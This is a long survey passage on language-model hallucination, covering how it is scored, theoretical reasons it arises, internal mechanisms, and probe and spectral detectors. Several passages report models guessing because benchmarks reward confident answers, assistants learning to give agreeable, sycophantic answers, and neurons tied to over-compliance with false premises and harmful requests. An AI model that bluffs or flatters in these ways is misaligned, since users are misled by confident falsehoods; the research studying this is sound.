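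A judge's 12% error rate distorts a hallucination score much more when hallucinations are rare than when they make up half of a model's claims. Suppose the judge mislabels 12% of hallucinated claims and 12% of accurate ones. If a filter cut the true hallucination rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate would fall from about 20% to 16%, and most of the claims still flagged would be accurate. Real judges may also err more in one direction. For instance, if a judge passes vague claims more readily than precise ones, a filter that makes answers vaguer would look better than it is.

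Comparing a short answer with a reference, as the AA-Omniscience grader does, is easier. Even so, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its wider set of tests in August, scores rose slightly and rankings hardly changed. Differences of about a percentage point between results from different graders are therefore unreliable.

Since 2023, the company Vectara has ranked models on whether they stay faithful to a supplied document, using a purpose-built detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a replacement, FaithJudge, which gives a language model a varied set of hallucinations labelled by people to help it judge faithfulness. Its developers report that these examples substantially improve the model's judgements.

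### What "without harming usefulness" means

A filter that blocks every answer removes every hallucination, so we also need to measure what the user loses, though no single number measures all of that loss.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Correct answers kept | Of the questions the model got right without the filter, the share it still gets right |
| Coverage | The share of questions, or of claims, that still get an answer |
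| Needless refusals | The share of questions on which the system abstains although the unfiltered answer was correct |
| Detail | The number of correct claims in an answer, or the share of objects in a picture that a description mentions |
| General ability | Scores on unrelated work, such as mathematics, programming and following instructions |

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the detector withheld 40 hallucinations and 190 correct answers. Needless refusals were therefore 19% of all answers, and the system kept 760 of the 950 correct answers, or 80%. A method that steers the hidden states might do harm without refusing any answers. If it corrected 40 wrong answers and spoiled 40 correct ones, coverage would be 100% and accuracy would not change. The damage would show only in the share of originally correct answers kept, which would be about 96%.

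Detail needs its own measure because long answers can lose content even when the model doesn't refuse. HalluHard's hallucination rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, so a model can lower it by making fewer, safer claims. Fan and colleagues judge up to five randomly chosen claims per response, which keeps long answers from dominating the average but doesn't show what a short answer left out. Measuring general ability matters most for methods that edit the weights, since those edits affect every prompt.

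Error and coverage should be plotted together, on a graph researchers often call a risk-coverage curve. To draw it, we rank the answers by a detector's score and withhold them one at a time, starting with the most suspect. At each step, we plot the error rate of the remaining answers against coverage, the share of answers that remain.

In an invented example, ten answers ranked from least to most suspect are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

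| Coverage | Wrong among the remaining answers | Error rate | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 100% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% | 100% |
| 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 86% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% | 86% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% | 71% |
| 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% | 57% |

The detector's AUROC is 0.81 because it ranks the wrong answer as more suspect in 17 of the 21 possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. Withholding answers at random would leave the error rate at about 30%, however many were withheld. A perfect detector would reduce it to zero at 70% coverage by withholding only the three wrong answers. To reach zero errors, this detector must also withhold three of the seven correct answers.

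A single published score is one point on such a graph. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 has about 91% coverage and 13% error if partial answers count as unanswered, while Carbon at its ceiling would have about 66% coverage and 2% error. We can't tell from these figures which model better separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones, because Fable 5.2 might also reach 2% error if it withheld its least certain answers.

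A filter should likewise be compared with simple withholding at equal coverage. If a larger set of answers followed the curve above, a filter that left a 20% error rate at 60% coverage would seem to have cut the error rate by a third. Withholding the most suspect 40% of answers would have cut it to 17%.

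## Why do models hallucinate even after good training?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers use example answers, human ratings and automatic scoring to turn the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the collection were true, and that the usual way of grading models helps hallucinations persist through post-training.

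### Writing true statements and recognising them

A model that writes only true statements must give false ones almost no probability, so it must in effect be able to tell the two apart. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They mix true statements, drawn as often as they occur in ordinary text, with an equal share of false ones picked at random. A statement counts as "judged true" if the base model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Their Corollary 1 links mistakes on this test to falsehoods in the model's own writing:

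err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of statements the model misjudges on the test, which the paper calls "Is-It-Valid".
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones. The threshold is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those same statements occur in the text.

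Suppose people write equally often about five birthdays, but the model's training sample includes only four of them. There are 1,825 possible statements (five people times 365 dates), of which 5 are true and 1,820 false. With no data on the fifth person, the model spreads that person's share of probability evenly over the year. Each date gets 1/1,825, just below the threshold of 1/1,820. The model therefore passes the four true statements from its training sample and rejects all the others, including the true one about the fifth person. That statement is a fifth of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The four statements it passes make up 80% of both the text and the model's output, so δ is zero. The corollary gives an error rate of at least 20% − 5/1,820, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model gets the fifth birthday right once in 365 attempts.

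The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each carry half the test's total weight. A true statement that the model underrates counts for half as much in the test as in ordinary text. If δ is small, the model still produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the text, and most of that output is false because very few of the possible low-probability statements are true. A false statement that the model overrates has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight.

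Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model produced its high-probability statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

A model could avoid the error by replying "I don't know" about the fifth person. In the example, that reply would make up a fifth of the model's output and none of the training text, so δ would rise to 20% and the corollary would no longer require any errors. A base model's training doesn't encourage such replies, because it rewards imitating text that seldom contains them. According to Kalai and colleagues, adding more of them to the training text would not solve the problem.

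### Facts seen once

To estimate how many facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of those birthdays are mentioned only once. Then about 20% of any further mentions would probably be of birthdays that aren't in the data. A base model trained on this data and asked about birthdays in the same proportions should get at least about 20% wrong. The birthdays mentioned once indicate how many the model has never seen, but they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised them.

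The full theorem subtracts corrections for chance and for lucky guesses. If 20% of facts appear only once in training and δ is zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million training examples, but only about 8% with one million. The theorem also assumes that no fact helps to predict another and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Birthdays fit these assumptions well. The theorem gives no useful minimum for the capitals of countries, because training text repeats them many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

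Invented references are harder to explain by facts that appear only once in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, points out that a paper's title usually appears in many places, so few titles should be seen only once. It suggests that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model of finite size cannot hold an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, so it may not retain some that it has seen.

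Models also make errors when they have everything they need to answer correctly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D.

### Why guessing survives later training

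The argument so far covers only base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, and it does reduce hallucination. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

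On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, but they raised its accuracy to 21.8%, above o4-mini's, while its error rate rose to 76.7%.

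The same grading discourages developers from adding filters. Kalai and colleagues had four models from 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether their two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the system abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

| | Correct, without filter | Correct, with filter | Wrong, without filter | Wrong, with filter |
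|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The filter removed more wrong answers than correct ones for every model, yet each model's accuracy fell. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the filter out. Kalai and colleagues would prefer each benchmark question to state the penalty for a wrong answer.

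These results establish that the incentive exists, but they don't measure how much of today's hallucination it causes. Developers can resist it, since Gemini 4 Carbon leaves at least a third of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer. Post-training may also encourage falsehoods by rewarding agreeable answers. Müller and colleagues cite research showing that people who rate answers prefer those that agree with them, and that five deployed assistants had learned to be agreeable.

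### Is some hallucination unavoidable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that no training method can eliminate hallucination. The paper treats a model as a computable function, meaning one that a computer program can carry out. It assumes that every question has exactly one right answer and counts any other answer as a hallucination.

The proof constructs an unfavourable answer key. All the models, including every stage of their training, are numbered from 0, and so are all possible questions. The right answer to question 0 is chosen to differ from model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Each model is wrong infinitely often if the right answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to and including that number. Model 5, for example,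 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question.

A model with a filter attached is still a computable function, so the proof covers it too. Xu and colleagues say the theorem no longer applies if the system can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database. They also concede that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

The weakness of the result is that its answer key is constructed only to defeat the models, and nothing suggests that birthdays or case law follow such a key. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but show that it matters little in practice. A model that went wrong only on prompts longer than a billion words would hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, but nobody would ever notice. They prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small with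 a suitable training method and enough good data. However, their proof assumes no patterns in the correct answers that a model could use to fill gaps, so "enough" presumably means data covering nearly everything people are likely to ask. Real data don't cover that much and omit facts such as Kalai's unrecorded birthday.

Other results concern how much a model can say without error. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, define a language as an infinite set of valid strings. An opponent picks one language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. The learner must produce new valid strings without invalid examples or feedback on its own strings. They prove that some algorithm always succeeds after a finite number of steps, even when it cannot identify the opponent's language.

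The algorithm succeeds by being cautious. Suppose the candidate languages are the multiples of 2, of 4 and of 8, and the opponent has so far revealed 8, 24 and 40. Further multiples of 8 are safe whichever candidate is correct. But if the correct language is the multiples of 2, the algorithm leaves out most of it. In general, the algorithm may have to keep narrowing its range forever.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most collections of candidate languages, no learner in a large class that includes next-token predictors can avoid invalid strings and still be able to produce every valid string it has not seen. The result assumes that the learner sees only valid examples. If it also sees strings marked as invalid, it can achieve both goals for any countable list of languages. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback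 on errors in post-training may matter a great deal.

Detectors face a similar obstacle. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector trained only on correct statements must fail for most collections of languages, while one trained on labelled examples of both correct and incorrect statements can succeed. This is a good theoretical reason to include real hallucinations in a probe's training data. But the guarantee holds only after an unspecified number of examples, so we can't use it to predict how well a probe trained on a few thousand answers will work.

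All these results allow a model to avoid hallucinating by abstaining. As Kalai and colleagues note, a system that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else will never hallucinate, but it will answer few questions. Kalavasis and colleagues define breadth as all or nothing, so their theorem doesn't quantify how much coverage a useful assistant would have to give up.

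### Familiar names and compliant neurons

The theories explain why a model lacks a fact, but not why a trained assistant fails to say so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mechanism behind this failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximation of the model that is easier to interpret, made of "features", which are components that respond to recognisable things such as a particular name. They then traced how the features strengthen or weaken one another.

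Researchers found that a language model has a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar names and known answers suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name and answered correctly. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

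A model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. They suggest that the familiar name switched off the model's default refusal. This would also explain why models in the HalluHard experiment tended to abstain on made-up items and to hallucinate about real but obscure ones.

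The evidence comes from a few prompts to one fairly small model, and the researchers say their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But a different group found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues identified directions in the hidden states that mark a person or thing as known or unknown. Pushing the chat model's hidden states along these directions could make it refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They had found the directions using the base model, which suggests that post-training used a distinction the model had already learned.

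*H-Neurons*, a December 2025 study by Gao, Chen and colleagues, points to a more general tendency to go along with the user. The researchers repeatedly asked several open models the same trivia questions and collected those that a model got consistently right or consistently wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few neurons as possible, where neurons are the individual units of a feed-forward network. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations, including on biomedical questions and questions about invented things.

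The researchers then turned the activity of these neurons up and down. With more activity, the models more readily accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, gave up correct answers when the user expressed doubt, and complied with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance. This pattern suggests that the neurons make the model more inclined to supply whatever the prompt seems to call for, rather than storing particular falsehoods. Turning them down might therefore reduce hallucination, but might also make a model less willing to follow legitimate instructions.

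The same neurons predicted hallucinations in the base models, before any post-training. That fits the claim that hallucination begins in pretraining. Human ratings and benchmark scores probably did not create the tendency, though they may have strengthened it.

### What a filter can do about a missing fact

A filter on a model's hidden states, weights or logits cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as Kalai's birthday. At best, it can make the model abstain instead of guessing. If the filter blocked a wrong date for the fifth person in the example above and made the model choose another, the new date would have a 1 in 364 chance of being right. A filter that looked up the person's birthday could give the right date, but the fact would come from the source it consulted.

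A filter has a better chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one when the model has the fact but fails to state it. The model may have been told to lie, as in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, sampling may have picked an unlucky token, or the model may have answered without working through the steps, as DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done with the letters. Misconceptions repeated in the training text are harder to correct. A filter could favour the truth if the model learned it alongside the myth, but if the model learned only the myth, its internal states may give no sign that anything is wrong.

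On AA-Omniscience, a perfect detector that turned every wrong answer into an abstention would raise Fable 5.2's net score from 67 to 79 but leave its accuracy at 79%. To raise accuracy, a filter would have to bring out correct answers that the model has but did not give.

Models may seldom know the right answer when they give a wrong one on questions like those in SimpleQA. In an experiment on that benchmark, Kalai and colleagues told four models always to answer, and had each one choose the better of its own two attempts. Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, whereas abstaining when the attempts disagreed had cut wrong answers by between 10 and 32 points. Two attempts are a small sample, and a model may be a poor judge of its own answers, so a better method could recover more correct answers. When a filter raises accuracy, researchers can sample the unfiltered model many times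 on the questions the filter corrected. If the right answers appear more often than chance would produce, the model probably had some of the knowledge already.

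## Can a hallucination be detected in a model's internal geometry?

A small classifier, or probe, trained on a model's hidden states can often distinguish the model's wrong answers from its right ones, at least when the questions resemble those in the classifier's training data. Since 2024, researchers have also proposed detectors based on eigenvalues or singular values, several of which are meant to work with few or no labelled examples. These spectral detectors do pick up a signal, but it is less clear that they detect anything that a plain probe or the model's token probabilities would miss.

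### Probes and semantic entropy

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). In the earlier two-dimensional example, weights of −1 and 1 give the hallucinated state (1, 2) a total of 1 and a score of 0.73. The correct state (2, 1) gets a total of −1 and a score of 0.27. Training fits the weights to answers already labelled right or wrong.

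In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built SAPLMA, a probe that predicts from a model's hidden states whether its text is correct. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the first such probes. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simple true-or-false statements to show that truth corresponds to a direction in the hidden states, and that this direction influences the model's behaviour. Hadas Orgad and colleagues then found that the information about correctness is mainly in a few specific tokens. Their probes could also pick the right answer from several that a model had generated, which suggests that models sometimes have the right answer but fail to give it. However, the probes did poorly on datasets that required different skills than their training data did.

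The 2024 detector by Farquhar and colleagues computes semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. It groups answers with the same meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If five answers all name the same protein, the entropy is 0. If three name one protein and the other two name two different ones, it is 0.95, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. The method needs no labels, but it has to generate and compare several extra answers for every question. Jannik Kossen and colleagues reduced this computation by training a probe to predict the semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run.

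A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is wrong. In 2025, Oscar Obeso and colleagues used web searches to label individual names, dates and citations in long answers as real or invented, then trained probes to flag the invented ones while the model is still writing. On Llama-3.3-70B, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

### EigenScore

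*INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, which also measures disagreement between answers, but does so by comparing their hidden states. The method samples several answers to one question, represents each by a hidden-state vector, and computes the covariance matrix of those vectors. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method also regularises the matrix, which usually means adding a small constant to the diagonal so that the logarithms stay finite when all the answers coincide.

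Suppose a model answered one question four times and ended in the four states of the earlier table. Their covariance matrix had eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5. The EigenScore is the average of the eigenvalues' natural logarithms, which is 0.41. If the states were ten times closer to their average, both eigenvalues would be 100 times smaller and the score would fall to −4.2. A high score means the answers are far apart, which the detector treats as a sign of guessing. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore needs no training and misses errors that a model repeats every time.

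*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared EigenScore and semantic entropy on four sets of questions with two models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. EigenScore had the higher AUROC in six of the eight combinations, but its scores varied more, from 0.45 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.82, compared with 0.59 to 0.78 for semantic entropy.

LLM-Check (2024), by Gaurang Sriramanan and colleagues, adapts the idea to a single answer by computing a covariance matrix from the hidden states of that answer's tokens. It also applies a similar formula to attention tables, usually called attention maps. The eigenvalues of such a map lie on its diagonal, so the formula adds up the logarithms of each token's attention to itself.

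### LapEigvals: an attention map as a graph

Binkowski and colleagues wanted to use more of the map. They treat it as a graph, in which the tokens are points and the attention weights are the strengths of the links between them. Their hypothesis is that hallucinations come with bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. Graph theorists study bottlenecks with a matrix called the Laplacian, so Binkowski and colleagues define one for attention:

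L = D − A

Here A is the attention map, and D is a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry of D is the average attention that one token receives from itself and all later tokens.

The three-token map from the start is small enough to work through by hand. Its rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and each column lists the attention that one token receives.

| Token | Average attention received | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
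|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Subtracting A from D gives a Laplacian with rows (−0.5, 0, 0), (−0.3, −0.1, 0) and (−0.2, −0.5, 0). Everything above the diagonal is zero, so the eigenvalues are again the diagonal entries. From largest to smallest, they are 0, −0.1 and −0.5.

An eigenvalue is large when later tokens attend strongly to a token that attends little to itself. Suppose the second row were (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the third (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so that token 2 attends mostly to token 1 and token 3 attends mostly to token 2. Token 2 would then receive 0.45 on average and give itself 0.1, so its eigenvalue would be 0.35. The eigenvalues depend only on the diagonal and the column averages, so two maps with quite different links can have the same eigenvalues.

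The detector, LapEigvals, repeats the calculation for every attention head in every layer and keeps the largest eigenvalues from each, usually 100. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this gives 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis reduces them to 512, and a logistic regression turns these into a score. The regression needs labelled answers from the same model. To label the answers, Binkowski and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each one with a reference. They trained the regression on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest.

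The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 on six sets of questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, with the best result on TriviaQA. Changing the prompt made little difference (0.88 to 0.90 across four prompts). Probes that used all layers beat those that used the best single layer, so the signal seems to be spread through the model. The method is less practical for short texts, because a text must have at least 100 tokens to supply 100 eigenvalues per head.

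### Four graph measures with little training

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) uses a second way to turn attention into a graph, which ignores the direction of the links. It averages the two directions of attention between each pair of tokens, then averages over a layer's heads. In the three-token map, this gives links of 0.15 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.1 between 1 and 3, and 0.25 between 2 and 3. The Laplacian now has each token's total link strength on the diagonal and the negated link strengths everywhere else. Its rows are (0.25, −0.15, −0.1), (−0.15, 0.4, −0.25) and (−0.1, −0.25, 0.35), and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.37 and 0.63.

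Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the tokens. The pattern for the eigenvalue 0 gives every token the same value. The pattern for 0.63 gives tokens 2 and 3, which are the most strongly linked, values of opposite sign. Large eigenvalues belong to patterns that change sharply between closely linked tokens, much as a high frequency in sound means rapid change over time.

Noël breaks the hidden states into these patterns and computes four measures. The table shows their values for invented hidden states with one number per token.

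| Measure | Definition | States 0, 1, 1 | States 0, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | The second-smallest eigenvalue, which is low when some tokens are nearly cut off from the rest | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Smoothness | 1 minus the variation across links, as a share of the most that states of this size could have | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| High-frequency energy ratio | The share of the states' squared size in the upper half of the patterns (here only the last) | 1% | 97% |
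| Spectral entropy | How evenly the squared size is spread over the patterns | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The Fiedler value depends only on the attention, so it is the same for both sets of states. The states 0, 1, −1 are rough because tokens 2 and 3 are closely linked but have opposite values, yet their entropy is still low. As *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) explains, the energy ratio measures how much energy lies in the high-frequency patterns, while the entropy measures only how broadly the energy is spread.

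#### Valid and invalid proofs

Noël tested the measures on mathematical proofs, where an invalid proof that a model presents as valid is a kind of hallucination. Seven open models with up to 8 billion weights processed 454 proofs of competition problems, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One measure at one layer, with one threshold, classified 86% to 96% of the proofs correctly when Noël chose all three using the same proofs. Accuracy was 83% to 86% under nested cross-validation, which uses separate proofs for tuning and testing. Calling every proof invalid would have been about 57% accurate.

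These results are hard to interpret because people wrote all 154 of the proofs originally labelled valid and models wrote all 300 of the invalid ones, so a detector could succeed by distinguishing human from model writing. To check this, Noël compared 16 sound model-written proofs with 16 unsound ones, and only the Fiedler value separated them reliably. Noël also damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or swapping in the wrong lemma. The energy ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.38, a difference of 1.1 times the typical spread within a group. In the main comparison, the best measure for the same model differed by three times the spread. If the values followed bell curves of equal width, those differences would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.78 and 0.98. The damaged proofs suggest that logic affects the measures, but deleting steps also shortens a proof, which may affect them too.

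Noël also changed the labels. When the detector classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël often found that Lean had run out of time or lacked an import, and relabelled the proof as valid. Such corrections are reasonable in principle, but each one turned an apparent detector error into a success. The number of relabelled proofs ranged from 33 to 51 depending on which model processed them, although a proof's validity doesn't depend on the model processing it. In an audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 14% were incomplete, and the model that wrote them had stated that it failed.

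On 227 ordinary written solutions to mathematics problems, the difference between valid and invalid solutions shrank to 0.78 times the spread. The detector classified 77.1% correctly, while always choosing the more common class would have been right 76.6% of the time. On a balanced subset, the detector classified 68.4% correctly. Most text that people ask chatbots for is more like these solutions than like Lean.

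#### Faulty tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands such as a request to a calendar or a bank. A hallucinated call may name a function that does not exist or supply an invented value, and a detector placed before the tool could block the call. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) applied the four measures to 1,000 calls from each of three models, of which 20% to 22% were hallucinated. The best combinations of five measurements reached AUROCs of 0.845 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.875 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 0.900 for Mistral 7B.

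Noël puts more emphasis on another result, in which a detector based on smoothness at one layer of Llama caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls (98.2%). But only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were hallucinated, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. The table shows the effect on the valid calls.

| Detector | Hallucinated calls caught | Valid calls wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
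| Llama, smoothness at one layer | 98% | 88% | 0.541 |
| Mistral, entropy at one layer | 95% | 88% | not given |
| Mistral, five measurements | 82% | 14% | 0.900 |
| Flagging every call | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

The single-layer detectors are barely better than flagging everything. Noël makes the same criticism of perplexity, which caught nearly all of Qwen's hallucinated calls by flagging almost every call. The combination for Mistral is much more useful, since blocking the calls it flags would cut the share of hallucinated calls from 20.7% to about 5%, at 72% coverage.

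Noël describes the method as training-free because it learns no weights, but it still needs 50 to 100 labelled calls to set the threshold for each model and each substantially different set of tools. Labels are also needed to determine whether high or low values indicate an error. In the proof study, valid proofs had higher spectral entropy than invalid ones in ordinary models, but in the tool-call study, hallucinated calls had higher entropy than valid ones. This conflict weakens Noël's explanation that hallucination is a change of state in which attention dissolves into noise.

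### D-Score: counting active directions

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) needs only one pass through a text and no graph. It collects the hidden states of all the text's tokens at one layer into a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values. The score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ times the largest, where τ is a chosen tolerance. If the singular values were 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and τ were 4, the cut-off would be 2.5 and the score would be 3.

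Raimondi and colleagues reason that a model reading a false claim may represent both the claim and some evidence against it. If the evidence occupies separate directions, more singular values will be large. They prove that the score rises by at least q when a text adds q strong enough directions perpendicular to those already in use. The proof doesn't establish that false claims add such directions. The theory also covers only errors that the model can recognise internally, so an invented birthday might go undetected.

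The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B to read texts in which annotators had marked hallucinations. On FAVA, a collection of factual errors, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.67. On summaries from RAGTruth, which tests faithfulness to a source, it was between 0.57 and 0.62. Even the best of these results is weak in practice. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of texts without hallucinations, the detector caught 18% of the hallucinated ones.

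These figures may also be too high. Raimondi and colleagues report the best layer for each model, which a user could not know in advance. Text length alone could also produce some of the correlation. The score can't exceed the number of tokens, so longer texts have more room for high scores. They also have more opportunities for an error, and one marked error is enough for a text to count as hallucinated. Raimondi and colleagues recommend testing texts of similar length separately.

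They tried to test the theory by removing hallucinated texts that the model, when asked, did not identify as hallucinated. If the score detects internal conflict, it should perform better on the remaining texts. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC on FAVA rose from 0.67 to 0.73. For Vicuna it rose by less than 0.02, and for Llama-2 it did not change.

### HARP: the directions that barely affect the next token

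HARP uses singular values to select directions in the hidden state, then trains a classifier on the hidden state's components along those directions. The singular values come from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into logits, and they measure how strongly each direction affects the logits. Hu and colleagues keep roughly the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. They call these the "reasoning subspace", on the theory that the model uses them for intermediate work that it does not express in the next token.

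For each token in an answer, the program computes the hidden state's position along these directions. A small neural network converts the positions into a score, and the answer's score is that of its most suspicious token. In Hu and colleagues' example, a model outputs "Shanghai" as the capital of the United States, and that word scores 0.73. Across four sets of questions and two models, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93.

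Hu and colleagues checked that the choice of directions matters. When they used random directions, or the same number of hidden-state features without projection, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.76, at least 0.12 below the selected directions in every case. They also showed that removing the selected directions left the most likely next token near the top of the ranking. Neither result rules out that the directions record something simpler than reasoning, such as how familiar the question is.

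The test set makes this possibility more serious. Hu and colleagues generated ten answers to each question. They trained only on questions the model got right at least once, but tested on the rest of those questions plus every question the model never got right. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from separating hard questions from easy ones. That would still be useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but it is easier than separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

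If HARP's results hold up, anyone who deletes small singular values as noise may be discarding the directions that best reveal a hallucination.

### Does the spectrum add anything?

A spectral detector's added complexity is justified only if it beats simpler methods on the same answers. The alternative that needs the least compute uses the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens, for example through perplexity, which is high when those probabilities are low. The other obvious alternative is a probe trained on complete hidden states.

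| Detector | Its AUROC | Token probabilities | Trained hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, as run by Hu and colleagues | 0.45–0.82 | 0.31–0.83 | none |
| LapEigvals | 0.69–0.89 | none in the main results | none in the main results |
| Energy ratio on proofs | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Five measurements on tool calls | 0.85–0.90 | 0.28–0.79 | figures from another study only |
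| D-Score | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.57 | none |
| HARP | 0.84–0.93 | 0.31–0.83 | 0.63–0.74, at reduced width |

EigenScore beat perplexity in four of Hu and colleagues' eight combinations and lost in the other four, although it needs several answers where perplexity needs one. D-Score beat the token-probability methods every time. But the published results of the token-probability methods on FAVA are identical for Llama-2 and Llama-3 in three of the four columns. That is very unlikely for two different models, so the comparison needs repeating.

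On tool calls, the detector's advantage over perplexity depends on how many measurements it combines. Smoothness at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral, against 0.71 and 0.79 for perplexity. For Qwen, smoothness reached 0.81 and perplexity only 0.28, but an AUROC that far below 0.5 means perplexity mostly ranks the calls in the wrong order, and reversing it would give 0.72. Combinations of five measurements beat perplexity more clearly. However, a model with 32 layers and four measures per layer has 128 measurements and about 265 million ways to choose five. Searching even a small fraction of these on 1,000 calls could find combinations that work partly by luck.

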